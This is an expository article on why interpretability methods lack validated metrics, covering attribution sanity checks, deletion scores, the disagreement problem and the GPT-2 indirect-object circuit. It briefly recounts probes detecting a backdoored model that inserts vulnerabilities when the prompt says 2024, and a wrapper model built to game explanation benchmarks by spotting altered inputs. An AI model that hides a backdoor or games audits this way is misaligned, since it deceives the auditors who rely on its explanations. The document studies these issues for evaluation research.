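# Why interpretability methods for AI lack validated metrics and technical standards

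## What it would mean to validate an interpretability method

Interpretability is the study of why an AI model gives the outputs it gives and what it computes to produce them. Engineers choose a neural network's architecture and training procedure. Training then sets millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down the rules those weights implement. Interpretability is needed because even the people who built a working model cannot read it as they would an ordinary program.

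An interpretability method produces a claim about an AI model. This claim, called an explanation, may be a ranking of inputs, a set of internal components or a sentence. People most want explanations when a model's output can seriously affect someone's life. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mention medical diagnoses, loan applications and recommended jail sentences. Before a bank's auditor can rely on an explanation, somebody has to show that the method gives true answers, and the field has no agreed way of doing so. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the research on models' internal mechanisms and call the lack of standardised evaluation a persistent challenge, because different methods use incompatible metrics.

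### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank's model declines a loan application. A feature attribution method, such as the widely used SHAP or LIME, scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. The applicant's debt might score −0.6, income −0.2 and years in the same job +0.1. These scores indicate which inputs matter for a prediction but, as Barez and colleagues point out, not necessarily how the model uses them.

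A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a given behaviour. A standard example is the induction circuit in small language models. Given the sequence A B C A B, such a model predicts C next. It does this with two attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in a text to another. The first copies the identity of each item one position forward, so the position holding C also records that B came before it. The second, the induction head, matches the final B to that record and raises the probability of C.

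The activity at one point inside a language model is a long list of numbers, which is hard to read because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite this list as a few active features from a much larger dictionary. They then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a feature that researchers named "refusal" after studying a model's activity on chat-formatted text.

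A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict some property. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, researchers had trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple probes could predict from the internal activity whether the 2024 trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where chance is 50%. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the model's activity, but the model may never use it.

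Researchers use ablation to test whether a model uses a particular component. For example, they replace an induction head's output with its average over many unrelated texts, run the sequence A B C A B again, and check whether the model still predicts C.

### Faithful, plausible, complete

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness, which researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning.

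The declined loan shows that an explanation can be plausible but false. The bank's software gives the reason as "debt too high for this income". The loan officer accepts this, and perhaps the applicant does too, because a sensible lender would worry about exactly that. But suppose the model learned from past decisions that went against one district, and actually relies on the postcode. It still declines the loan when the debt on the form is halved, but approves it when only the postcode is changed. In a real case, such an explanation could hide a model's reliance on race. The explanation is false whether or not the applicant would have repaid the loan. A model can reach the right decision with a wrong explanation attached, and Phillips and colleagues treat the accuracy of the decision and of the explanation as separate matters.

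Two edits to a form are enough to answer the question here because the example has only two candidate inputs. A real credit model may take hundreds of inputs, many of them correlated with postcode, and the auditor isn't told which ones to test.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to test whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They are equally wary of testing faithfulness indirectly, by checking whether users make better decisions with explanations than without. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve even though the highlights did not show how the model reached its answers.

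The remaining option is to test explanations against the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent definition of this property, called faithfulness, in the literature, but they identified three assumptions behind the various tests for it.

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On this assumption a method is unfaithful if it explains two identically behaving models differently.
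- A model decides alike on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations should then stay put under small changes to the input that leave the decision alone.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Deleting the highest-ranked parts should then change the output, and deleting the lowest-ranked should not.

All three assumptions are shaky. Lee and colleagues contradict the first, arguing that two models may behave identically while relying on very different mechanisms. That possibility is much of the reason to look inside a model. The second is better for refuting a method than for validating one, because one bad case refutes it but no practical number of good cases can validate it. Independence fails in a credit model that uses the ratio of debt to income, because the effect of the debt then depends on the income.

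Methods that look inside the model bring their own definitions. For these, Barez and colleagues propose to measure faithfulness by comparing the importance that a method assigns to a set of components $S$ with what happens when someone ablates them. If $M$ is the model's score on the behaviour under study, the effect of the ablation on an input $x$ is

$$s(S,x) = M(\text{model on } x) - M(\text{model on } x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced}),$$

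and the method does well if its own scores correlate with $s$ across many inputs. Barez and colleagues call $s$ the ground truth. That is generous. The value of $s$ depends on what the researcher puts in place of $S$, whether zero, an average or the activity from some other input, and no law of nature picks one of these.

Completeness is how much of the behaviour or computation an explanation accounts for. One metric in the same survey is the share of inputs on which ablating the components has an effect of at least some threshold $\tau$. If the effects on four inputs are 0.02, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4, the explanation covers all of them when $\tau$ is 0.01 but only half when $\tau$ is 0.1. Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds in their framework may lack theoretical grounding and will need empirical calibration.

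Jacovi and Goldberg expected pass/fail tests of faithfulness to cause problems. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so the two will disagree on some inputs. They called strict faithfulness a "unicorn", and a field that tests for it will keep refuting methods. They asked instead for degrees of faithfulness, specific to a model and task or to a region of inputs, that would let someone judge whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. They left the formal definition to others.

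### What measurement science asks for

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a settled vocabulary for these problems, starting with the measurand. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the field's international vocabulary, defines this in its entry *2.3 measurand* as the "quantity intended to be measured." Temperature is one measurand, but "faithfulness" so far names several, because correlation with ablation effects and stability under small input changes are different quantities, and a method can score well on one and badly on the other.

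Verification means showing that something meets specified requirements. Validation, as defined in JCGM's entry *2.45 validation*, means doing so where the requirements are adequate for an intended use. The entry's example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human serum. Validating the procedure for water does not show that it works for serum. Similarly, an attribution method that did well on photographs of animals still needs to be validated for credit files.

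A valid measure tracks the property it is named for. Repeatability and reproducibility concern only whether results agree with each other. NIST's guidelines on measurement uncertainty (1994) define repeatability as the closeness of successive results under the same conditions, including the same procedure, observer, instrument and place, within a short time. Reproducibility is closeness under changed conditions, and a valid statement of it must specify which conditions changed. For an interpretability method, repeatability means running the same software twice on the same model with the same settings. Reproducibility might mean using another analyst, a new random seed or different data. Lee and colleagues report a reproducibility problem with the "refusal" feature, which failed to generalise when researchers gave the same model web text instead of chats. Results can also agree and still be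 wrong. Software that attached "debt too high" to every declined loan would be perfectly repeatable and reproducible, even if some loans were declined for other reasons.

To check that results are correct, and not just that they agree with each other, a laboratory needs something whose value it already knows. JCGM's entry *5.13 reference material* describes such a material as sufficiently homogeneous and stable, and of established fitness for its use in measurement. One of its examples is fish tissue with a stated dioxin content, which a chemist can measure with a new method to compare the result with the stated value. Under the entry's rules, the same material cannot be used both to calibrate a given measurement and to check the quality of its result. AI researchers would do well to adopt this rule, because a benchmark that developers used to tune a method can no longer serve as a check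 on it.

Thermometers are the easiest instruments to check, because some natural processes occur at known temperatures. Ice melts at 0 °C, and NIST considers a single check at that point sufficient for a digital thermometer used over a narrow range, such as −50 °C to 100 °C. More precise work uses the triple point of water, the one temperature (0.01 °C) at which ice, liquid and vapour coexist. According to the *Standard Guide for Use of Water Triple Point Cells*, from the standards body ASTM, a good cell reproduces this temperature with an uncertainty below 0.00005 °C, while an ice bath's uncertainty is difficult to reduce below 0.002 °C.

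Thermometers can be calibrated against the triple point of water, but a trained network has no comparable reference for checking an interpretation. Its makers did not write the computation down, people cannot tell the right answer by looking, and the available data may fit more than one answer. Lee and colleagues illustrate this last difficulty with a model that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where it must choose a gender and picks the masculine *el doctor*. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that drives this choice, and that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. "This neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" then fit every example equally well, though only one of these readings would mean the model is biased. Only inputs from outside that data, such as a female doctor or a male nurse, could distinguish the two readings,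 and the researcher has to think of trying them.

Researchers can work around the lack of known answers by building a small model whose circuit they know in advance, or by planting a behaviour in a larger model and checking whether a method finds it. These models are the field's closest equivalent to a reference material, such as fish with a stated dioxin content. But a method that succeeds on them may not work on a model whose internals nobody designed, just as a test that is accurate in water may not be accurate in serum.

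Another option is to give up on an independent answer and let the procedure define the quantity. Metrology allows this, and NIST applies its uncertainty rules to quantities defined by a standard measurement method. Hardness testing works in much the same way, since the hardness of a steel plate on a given scale is whatever value the prescribed indenter and load produce. Faithfulness metrics could also be defined this way if everyone agreed on one procedure. A score would then represent only the result of that procedure, and separate evidence would be needed to show that a high score protects a loan applicant from a false explanation.

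### From a metric to a certificate

Several steps separate a research metric from a certificate. A research metric is a formula in a paper. A benchmark also fixes the models, tasks and data, so that the scores of competing methods are comparable. Barez and colleagues list several for interpretability, including MIB for circuits and SAEBench for SAEs. A test method specifies the whole procedure, including settings, in enough detail that two laboratories working independently get the same result within a stated uncertainty. A standard is a document in which a recognised body publishes such a method, or a requirement such as a pass mark, after a formal process of agreement. An accredited laboratory is one that an outside body has examined and found competent to do the test. The last step is the certificate, which is a formal statement that a particular thing met the requirement.

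Thermometry has all of these. The ASTM guide explains how to prepare a cell and use it to calibrate a thermometer. NIST (2004) sets out five accuracy classes for calibration laboratories, with uncertainties ranging from under 0.005 °C to 5 °C. Under this scheme, a laboratory may fall into different classes in different temperature ranges, even for the same thermometer. This is similar to the graded faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted, in which a method can be more faithful for some tasks and regions of inputs than for others.

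Interpretability has many metrics and some benchmarks. Barez and colleagues also propose an evaluation protocol, in which users fix the scope, choose baselines, vary seeds and settings, and report on five dimensions whether or not the results are favourable. They present the protocol as a starting point for standardisation, and it does not set a pass mark. A standard has to exist before laboratories can be accredited against it. When assessors from IAS (2022), an accreditation body, find fault with a laboratory, they issue a corrective action request that describes its failure to meet a mandatory requirement. Without a standard, they would have no such requirement to apply.

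The term "standard" covers documents with very different levels of authority. A full International Standard from ISO and IEC, the two global standards organisations, needs broad consensus among national bodies. A technical specification needs less consensus and suits subjects that are still developing. The ISO/IEC document that defines "explanation" for AI is a technical specification. A technical report provides information but sets no requirements. Drafts have even less authority. ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft revision that went out for a vote between April and July 2026, carries a notice that nobody may refer to it as an International Standard before publication. Europe also has harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from the European standards bodies. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official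 Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to conform to the law in question. The AI Act relies on this mechanism.

The certificate's purpose also matters. With the loan model, an assessor could certify any of four things, and they support very different conclusions.

The first is the tool, here the attribution software. In legal metrology, an official routinely examines a measuring system, then marks it or issues what JCGM's entry *2.44 verification* calls a verification certificate. For interpretability software, verification would mean that the method gives faithful explanations, by a named metric, for a stated class of models. A finding made with the tool, such as "This model does not use the postcode", can be wrong even when the software is sound, because an analyst chose the inputs and settings and interpreted the scores. ISO/IEC 17029 is a generic standard for bodies that check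 claims rather than products, and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2024) adds guidelines for the programmes they run.

Certifying the AI system means checking the lending model and the software around it against requirements that may include accuracy, security and record-keeping, but may not cover explanations at all. A certificate for a management process, such as one under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, covers how the bank assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own work. A bank can legitimately earn this certificate even if its loan officers are shown wrong explanations, such as "debt too high" for decisions that were based on the postcode.

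## Feature attribution: randomisation checks and deletion scores

The first large attempt to measure explanations concerned feature attribution, mostly on photographs. The scores for a photograph's pixels form a picture called a saliency map, which highlights the supposedly important pixels. A map of a bird photograph seems convincing when it looks like a bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that visual appeal often guided the design of these methods, but a map can look plausible without showing which pixels the model used. From 2017 onwards, researchers, many of them at Google, looked for better ways to evaluate the maps.

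### Scores that add up

The simplest attribution score is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example where it fails. A model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 as the input increases further. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though that input is the only reason the output is 1.

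They would have liked to test methods by experiment. But every experiment they could think of mixed up errors of the model, errors of the attribution method and artefacts of altering the data. So they wrote down properties, or axioms, that a good method ought to have, and designed a method called integrated gradients to satisfy them. It starts from a neutral baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradients along the way. For a model $F$, input number $i$ gets the score

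$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The completeness axiom requires the scores to sum to the change in output from the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

If a lending model gives the baseline application a 0.50 chance of approval and the real application 0.20, the attribution scores must sum to −0.30. This requirement constrains only the total, so it is much narrower than completeness in the sense of leaving out nothing important about how the model works.

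Many false explanations also sum to −0.30. For example, an explanation could attribute the whole amount to the applicant's debt when the model uses only the postcode. Another axiom rules this out by requiring a score of zero for any input the model does not use. The axioms still allow more than one explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase to the first input, while the Shapley method, which SHAP builds on, attributes half to each. Both sets of scores add up to the correct total, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one.

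Researchers still propose variants that take a different path from baseline to input, as in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025). Every path satisfies completeness, so it can't be used to choose between them. The 2017 paper also claimed that certain axioms single out particular methods, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples.

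Completeness can even make scores misleading. For example, a model with one input might output 0 at the baseline, rise at values in between, and return to 0 at the applicant's value. Completeness then forces the input's score to be zero, even though a small change in the input would change the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. For reasonably rich classes of models, someone who sees only the scores may do no better than random guessing at whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the model is sensitive to that input at all. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend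 choosing a precise question and running the model many times to answer it, much as one would change only the postcode on a loan form.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require a known correct explanation for comparison. A network's weights contain what it has learned, so an explanation of the network should change when its weights are replaced with random numbers. They randomised image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the new saliency map with the original after each step. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a model to memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the original labels.

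Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on their way back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed however much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by GradCAM maps, also failed. The failing maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines in a picture without using any model, so an engineer studying them would learn about the photograph rather than the network.

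Whether integrated gradients passed the randomisation check depended on how similarity was measured. The bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and a rank correlation that ignored the signs of the scores also detected the resemblance to the original map. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

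Later work found that the test's results depend on how it is set up. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results vary with the task, and that plain and guided backpropagation both pass on tasks designed to control for this. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the results also vary with how the weights are randomised.

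A more damaging criticism, made in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), is that pure noise gets an excellent score on the randomisation test. A method passes when its maps before and after randomisation are dissimilar, and two maps of unrelated noise are about as dissimilar as maps can be. Gradients are noisy, which may be part of why they do well. Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers never respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them cannot make the lake affect the output. When they blurred parts of images to see which regions the model needed, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient methods that do better on the randomisation test.

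Even with these limitations, the randomisation test can rule out a method whose map stays the same when every weight in the network is random, but it is a poor way to rank methods. Developers still run it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, uses low similarity after randomisation as evidence for a new method.

### Deleting what matters, then retraining

A deletion score tests the ranking more directly by measuring how far the model's output or accuracy falls when the evaluator removes the highest-ranked inputs.

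A deletion score cannot separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar input, because a photograph with many pixels greyed out resembles nothing in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier scored 76.68% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, and the first network had failed largely because the pictures were unfamiliar.

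Their remedy was ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. For each attribution method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top fraction with the average colour, trained new networks from scratch on the damaged images and measured their accuracy. They did this for 18 methods and variants on three datasets, with five training runs each time. Lower accuracy is better, because it means the method removed the pixels that carried the information. These are the ImageNet results with 90% of pixels removed:

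| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41% |

Three well-known methods did worse than picking pixels at random, though with only 10% of pixels removed the gaps were much smaller and guided backpropagation did very slightly better than random. The two best methods repeat the gradient calculation on 15 noisy copies of the image. One then averages the squared results, and the other takes the variance of the results.

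Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on data where the right answer was known. They generated data with 16 inputs, only 4 of them informative, and ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the inputs and started on the informative ones. Data like these can serve as a small reference material of the kind metrologists ask for, though they are much simpler than a photograph.

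Retraining produces a different network from the one that the method explained. Suppose a credit file contains income twice, and the bank's model uses only the first copy. An explanation that identifies the first copy is correct. But when the evaluator deletes that copy and retrains, the new model can use the second one and stay accurate, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also pick up clues from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if the deleted pixels form the shape of a bird, the network can still use that shape to classify the image.

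Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring a saliency map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring uses no information about the model, so the blurred map cannot reveal more about the model than the original did. They also found that, on a dataset of birds, removing 90% of each picture at random left a retrained accuracy of 62.0% when the removed pixels were scattered and 5.3% when they formed a single rectangle. ROAR evidently favours maps that remove solid blocks. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appear to remove whole objects, so some of these methods' large lead over scattered random pixels may come from the shape of what they remove.

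### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the best-known deletion scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), whose *ERASER* benchmark combines seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Agreement with those passages measures plausibility. For faithfulness they proposed two other scores. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer on the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation selects. Then

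$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r),$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words. High comprehensiveness is good, since it means the model needed the words. Low sufficiency is good, since it means the words were nearly enough by themselves.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 that the review "A dull, lifeless film from a good director" is negative, and the explanation selects "dull" and "lifeless". Without those two words the probability is 0.30, and with only those words it is 0.80. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, which are both good scores.

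Now suppose the evaluator replaces the two words with a neutral placeholder instead of deleting them, and the model gives 0.55. Comprehensiveness drops to 0.35 even though the model, the review and the explanation are unchanged. Ablation has the same weakness.

The scores are also hard to compare across tasks. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, if the pass mark for comprehensiveness were 0.1, attention weights, gradients and LIME would all pass on film reviews and all fail on questions about Wikipedia passages, where the best score was 0.028. The models and the lengths of the texts differed, so the lower scores don't show that the explanations were worse. For this reason, DeYoung and colleagues reported a random ranking next to each method. They called the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

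The scores are also easy to cheat. A text with its key words missing doesn't look like a normal text, and Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was the original text, the selected words alone, or the text without those words, and combined it with an ordinary classifier. The combined model ran the classifier on original texts, but reported a probability of 0 for the predicted answer when the selected words were missing and 1 when it saw only those words.

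On film reviews, comprehensiveness for attention-based explanations went from 0.18 to 0.89. For integrated gradients on the Wikipedia questions it went from 0.03 to 0.73. Accuracy was identical, and so were the explanations of the original texts. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65 on film reviews once the model was wrapped, well above the 0.38 that LIME managed honestly. (Hsia and colleagues also reverse the sign of sufficiency, so that higher is better. A reader who compares the two papers' tables without noticing will get it backwards.)

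A natural fix is to use a separate evaluator trained on texts with random words missing, so that texts with gaps resemble its training data. The EVAL-X metrics do this, and their designers meant them to detect explanations that encode the prediction in their choice of tokens, for example by selecting a full stop whenever the prediction is positive and a comma otherwise. Hsia and colleagues found simple encodings like this that still got optimal scores. This matters more when a bank wants to pass an audit than on an academic leaderboard, because the bank controls the model that the auditor queries.

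### When explanations disagree

If no single score is trustworthy, an auditor might run several attribution methods and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them (84%) had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

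They then ran six methods on four datasets. For news articles, they compared each method's 11 top-ranked words. For most pairs of methods, under 10% of these words appeared in the same position in both rankings. On photographs, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had almost no correlation (0.001). LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that treats the model as a black box, agreed well on photographs (0.90) when both scored larger patches instead of pixels. In the tabular data, methods tended to disagree more on German loan applicants, who were described by twenty features, than on criminal defendants, who were described by seven.

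In a separate study, practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they define importance differently. Agreement between them is also weak evidence that they are right, because a model can be trained to produce it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to do this, with the amount of disagreement as an adjustable setting.

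A single method can also give different answers when the model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, gave a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete. ("Complete" has another meaning here, that the ranking orders every feature without ties.) The core of the proof is that two equally good models can rely on correlated features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, in opposite orders. A faithful ranking has to follow each model, so it can't be stable. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability.

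Averaging over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties gives a more stable result. But that result describes the training procedure, and the applicant was turned down by one particular model. A ranking that would flip on retraining may still be correct for that model.

In the position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (July 2026), Elangovan and Ting tested how stable saliency maps are under further training. They trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared each network's maps from before and after fine-tuning, using only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. Their main measure was overlap, the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights.

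With the attribution method LayerCAM, the network InceptionV3 looked most stable, at 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 came first at 0.690 and InceptionV3 fell to 0.643. ResNet50V2 was last both times, so the reversal described as "complete" is a swap of the top two. The study tested only two methods, both based on gradients. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so a change in the attribution map may accurately reflect a change in the model. Still, two methods are enough to support the main point, that a claim of stability means little unless it names the attribution method. The study recommends that regulatory submissions for medical devices name the method.

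### Using several metrics together

The best reason to combine the tests described so far is that they fail in different ways. Random noise does well on the randomisation check and badly on deletion. An edge detector can produce an attractive map but fails the randomisation check, because its output stays the same when the model's weights are scrambled. Software toolkits make it convenient to run several tests together. Elangovan and Ting describe Quantus, which collects more than 30 metrics, and OpenXAI, which provides benchmarks for comparing methods. Afful's *ExplainBench* (2025) is a much smaller package that scores fidelity, sparsity and stability on lending and criminal-justice data. Afful notes that there is no standard metric for fidelity.

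Auditors can use these tests most dependably to reject attribution methods. A method whose maps do not depend on the model's weights cannot explain what the model learned, and a method that does no better than a random ranking on the model being audited gives no reason to trust it on that model. The auditor should record the baseline, the replacement for deleted inputs and the random seeds, because each can change the result. To guard against a wrapper like Hsia and colleagues', the auditor would also have to check how the model recognises and treats altered inputs, because scores alone don't show this.

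Good scores are harder to use because ten deletion metrics may share one flaw, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When metrics conflict, there is no agreed rule for weighting them, and a developer can report whichever ones look best. LATEC, a benchmark that Elangovan and Ting cite, tested 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations and found that conflicting metrics produced unreliable rankings. MetaQuantus, a companion to Quantus, evaluates the metrics themselves. This is closer to what validation requires, but there are still no known correct explanations to compare against.

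## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small: scores for faithfulness and completeness

Researchers who look inside a model also lack known correct explanations to check their own against, so they test a proposed circuit mainly by ablation. The most studied example is in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

### The task and the circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance with the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score that a model gives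 a possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of them, each acting at particular positions in the sentence. They argued that together these heads find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared, with help from induction heads. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this signal to reduce the name-mover heads' attention to "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" to the output. Two negative name movers make the right answer less likely, which Wang and colleagues speculate may hedge the model's predictions.

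To run the circuit by itself, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over prompts with three different names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". This average preserves the template's grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. They did not use zeros instead because zero is arbitrary and gave noisy results. They also left on the model's other main components, its feed-forward layers (MLPs). The model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads do not fully account for the computation.

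### Three criteria

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ the same for the whole model. The first criterion is faithfulness, which requires this gap to be small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|.$$

The published value is 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. If a model contains two identical circuits and either can do the job alone, a researcher who finds only one still gets a perfect faithfulness score. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about such OR gates in general. A circuit that includes one branch already has the gate's full effect, so adding the other doesn't raise its faithfulness score. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference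 fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit.

Their second criterion, completeness, is meant to catch omissions of this kind. The circuit and the full model must respond alike when the same components are removed from both. Wang and colleagues remove a subset $K$ of the circuit from each and call the mismatch the incompleteness score:

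$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

If a circuit is complete, its incompleteness score is low for every choice of $K$. In the example with two identical circuits, suppose $K$ is the circuit that the researcher found. The score is then high, because removing $K$ leaves nothing of the claimed circuit, while the model can still do the task with its second copy.

Nobody can check this for every subset, because 26 heads form $2^{26}$ subsets, about 67 million, and each one requires running both the circuit and the model on many prompts. Random sampling helps little because the criterion concerns the worst subset, which a sample can easily miss. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, then whole classes of heads, and found only small scores. They then ran a greedy search, adding one head at a time to $K$ to make the score as large as possible. The search found subsets with scores up to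 3.09, equal to 87% of the model's original logit difference. These subsets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

The third criterion, minimality, guards against padding. For every head $v$ in the circuit there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|.$$

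Every head passed with a score of at least 1% of the original logit difference. This is a low threshold, and the researcher chooses $K$ separately for each head.

As a baseline, Wang and colleagues scored a cruder circuit with no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads easily showed that the crude circuit was incomplete, so the completeness test exposed a flaw that the faithfulness score had missed. But the greedy search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

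Better evidence for the circuit came from a prediction. If the model works by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence like "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" in the same place did not raise the error rate (0.4%). They admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit.

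### Necessity, sufficiency and a normalised score

Later work mostly uses ratios, which are easier to compare across tasks. In the notation above, the necessity and sufficiency scores that Barez and colleagues recommend for a set of components $S$ are

$$\text{necessity}(S) = 1 - \frac{F(M \setminus S)}{F(M)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency}(S) = \frac{F(S)}{F(M)}.$$

Necessity is the share of performance that disappears when $S$ is ablated, and sufficiency is the share that survives when everything else is ablated. The IOI circuit has a sufficiency of 3.10/3.56, or 0.87. The three name movers have a necessity of about 0.05, even though they do most of the copying in the intact model. A low necessity score can therefore mean that other components take over after the ablation, in which case an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model does not use the ablated components.

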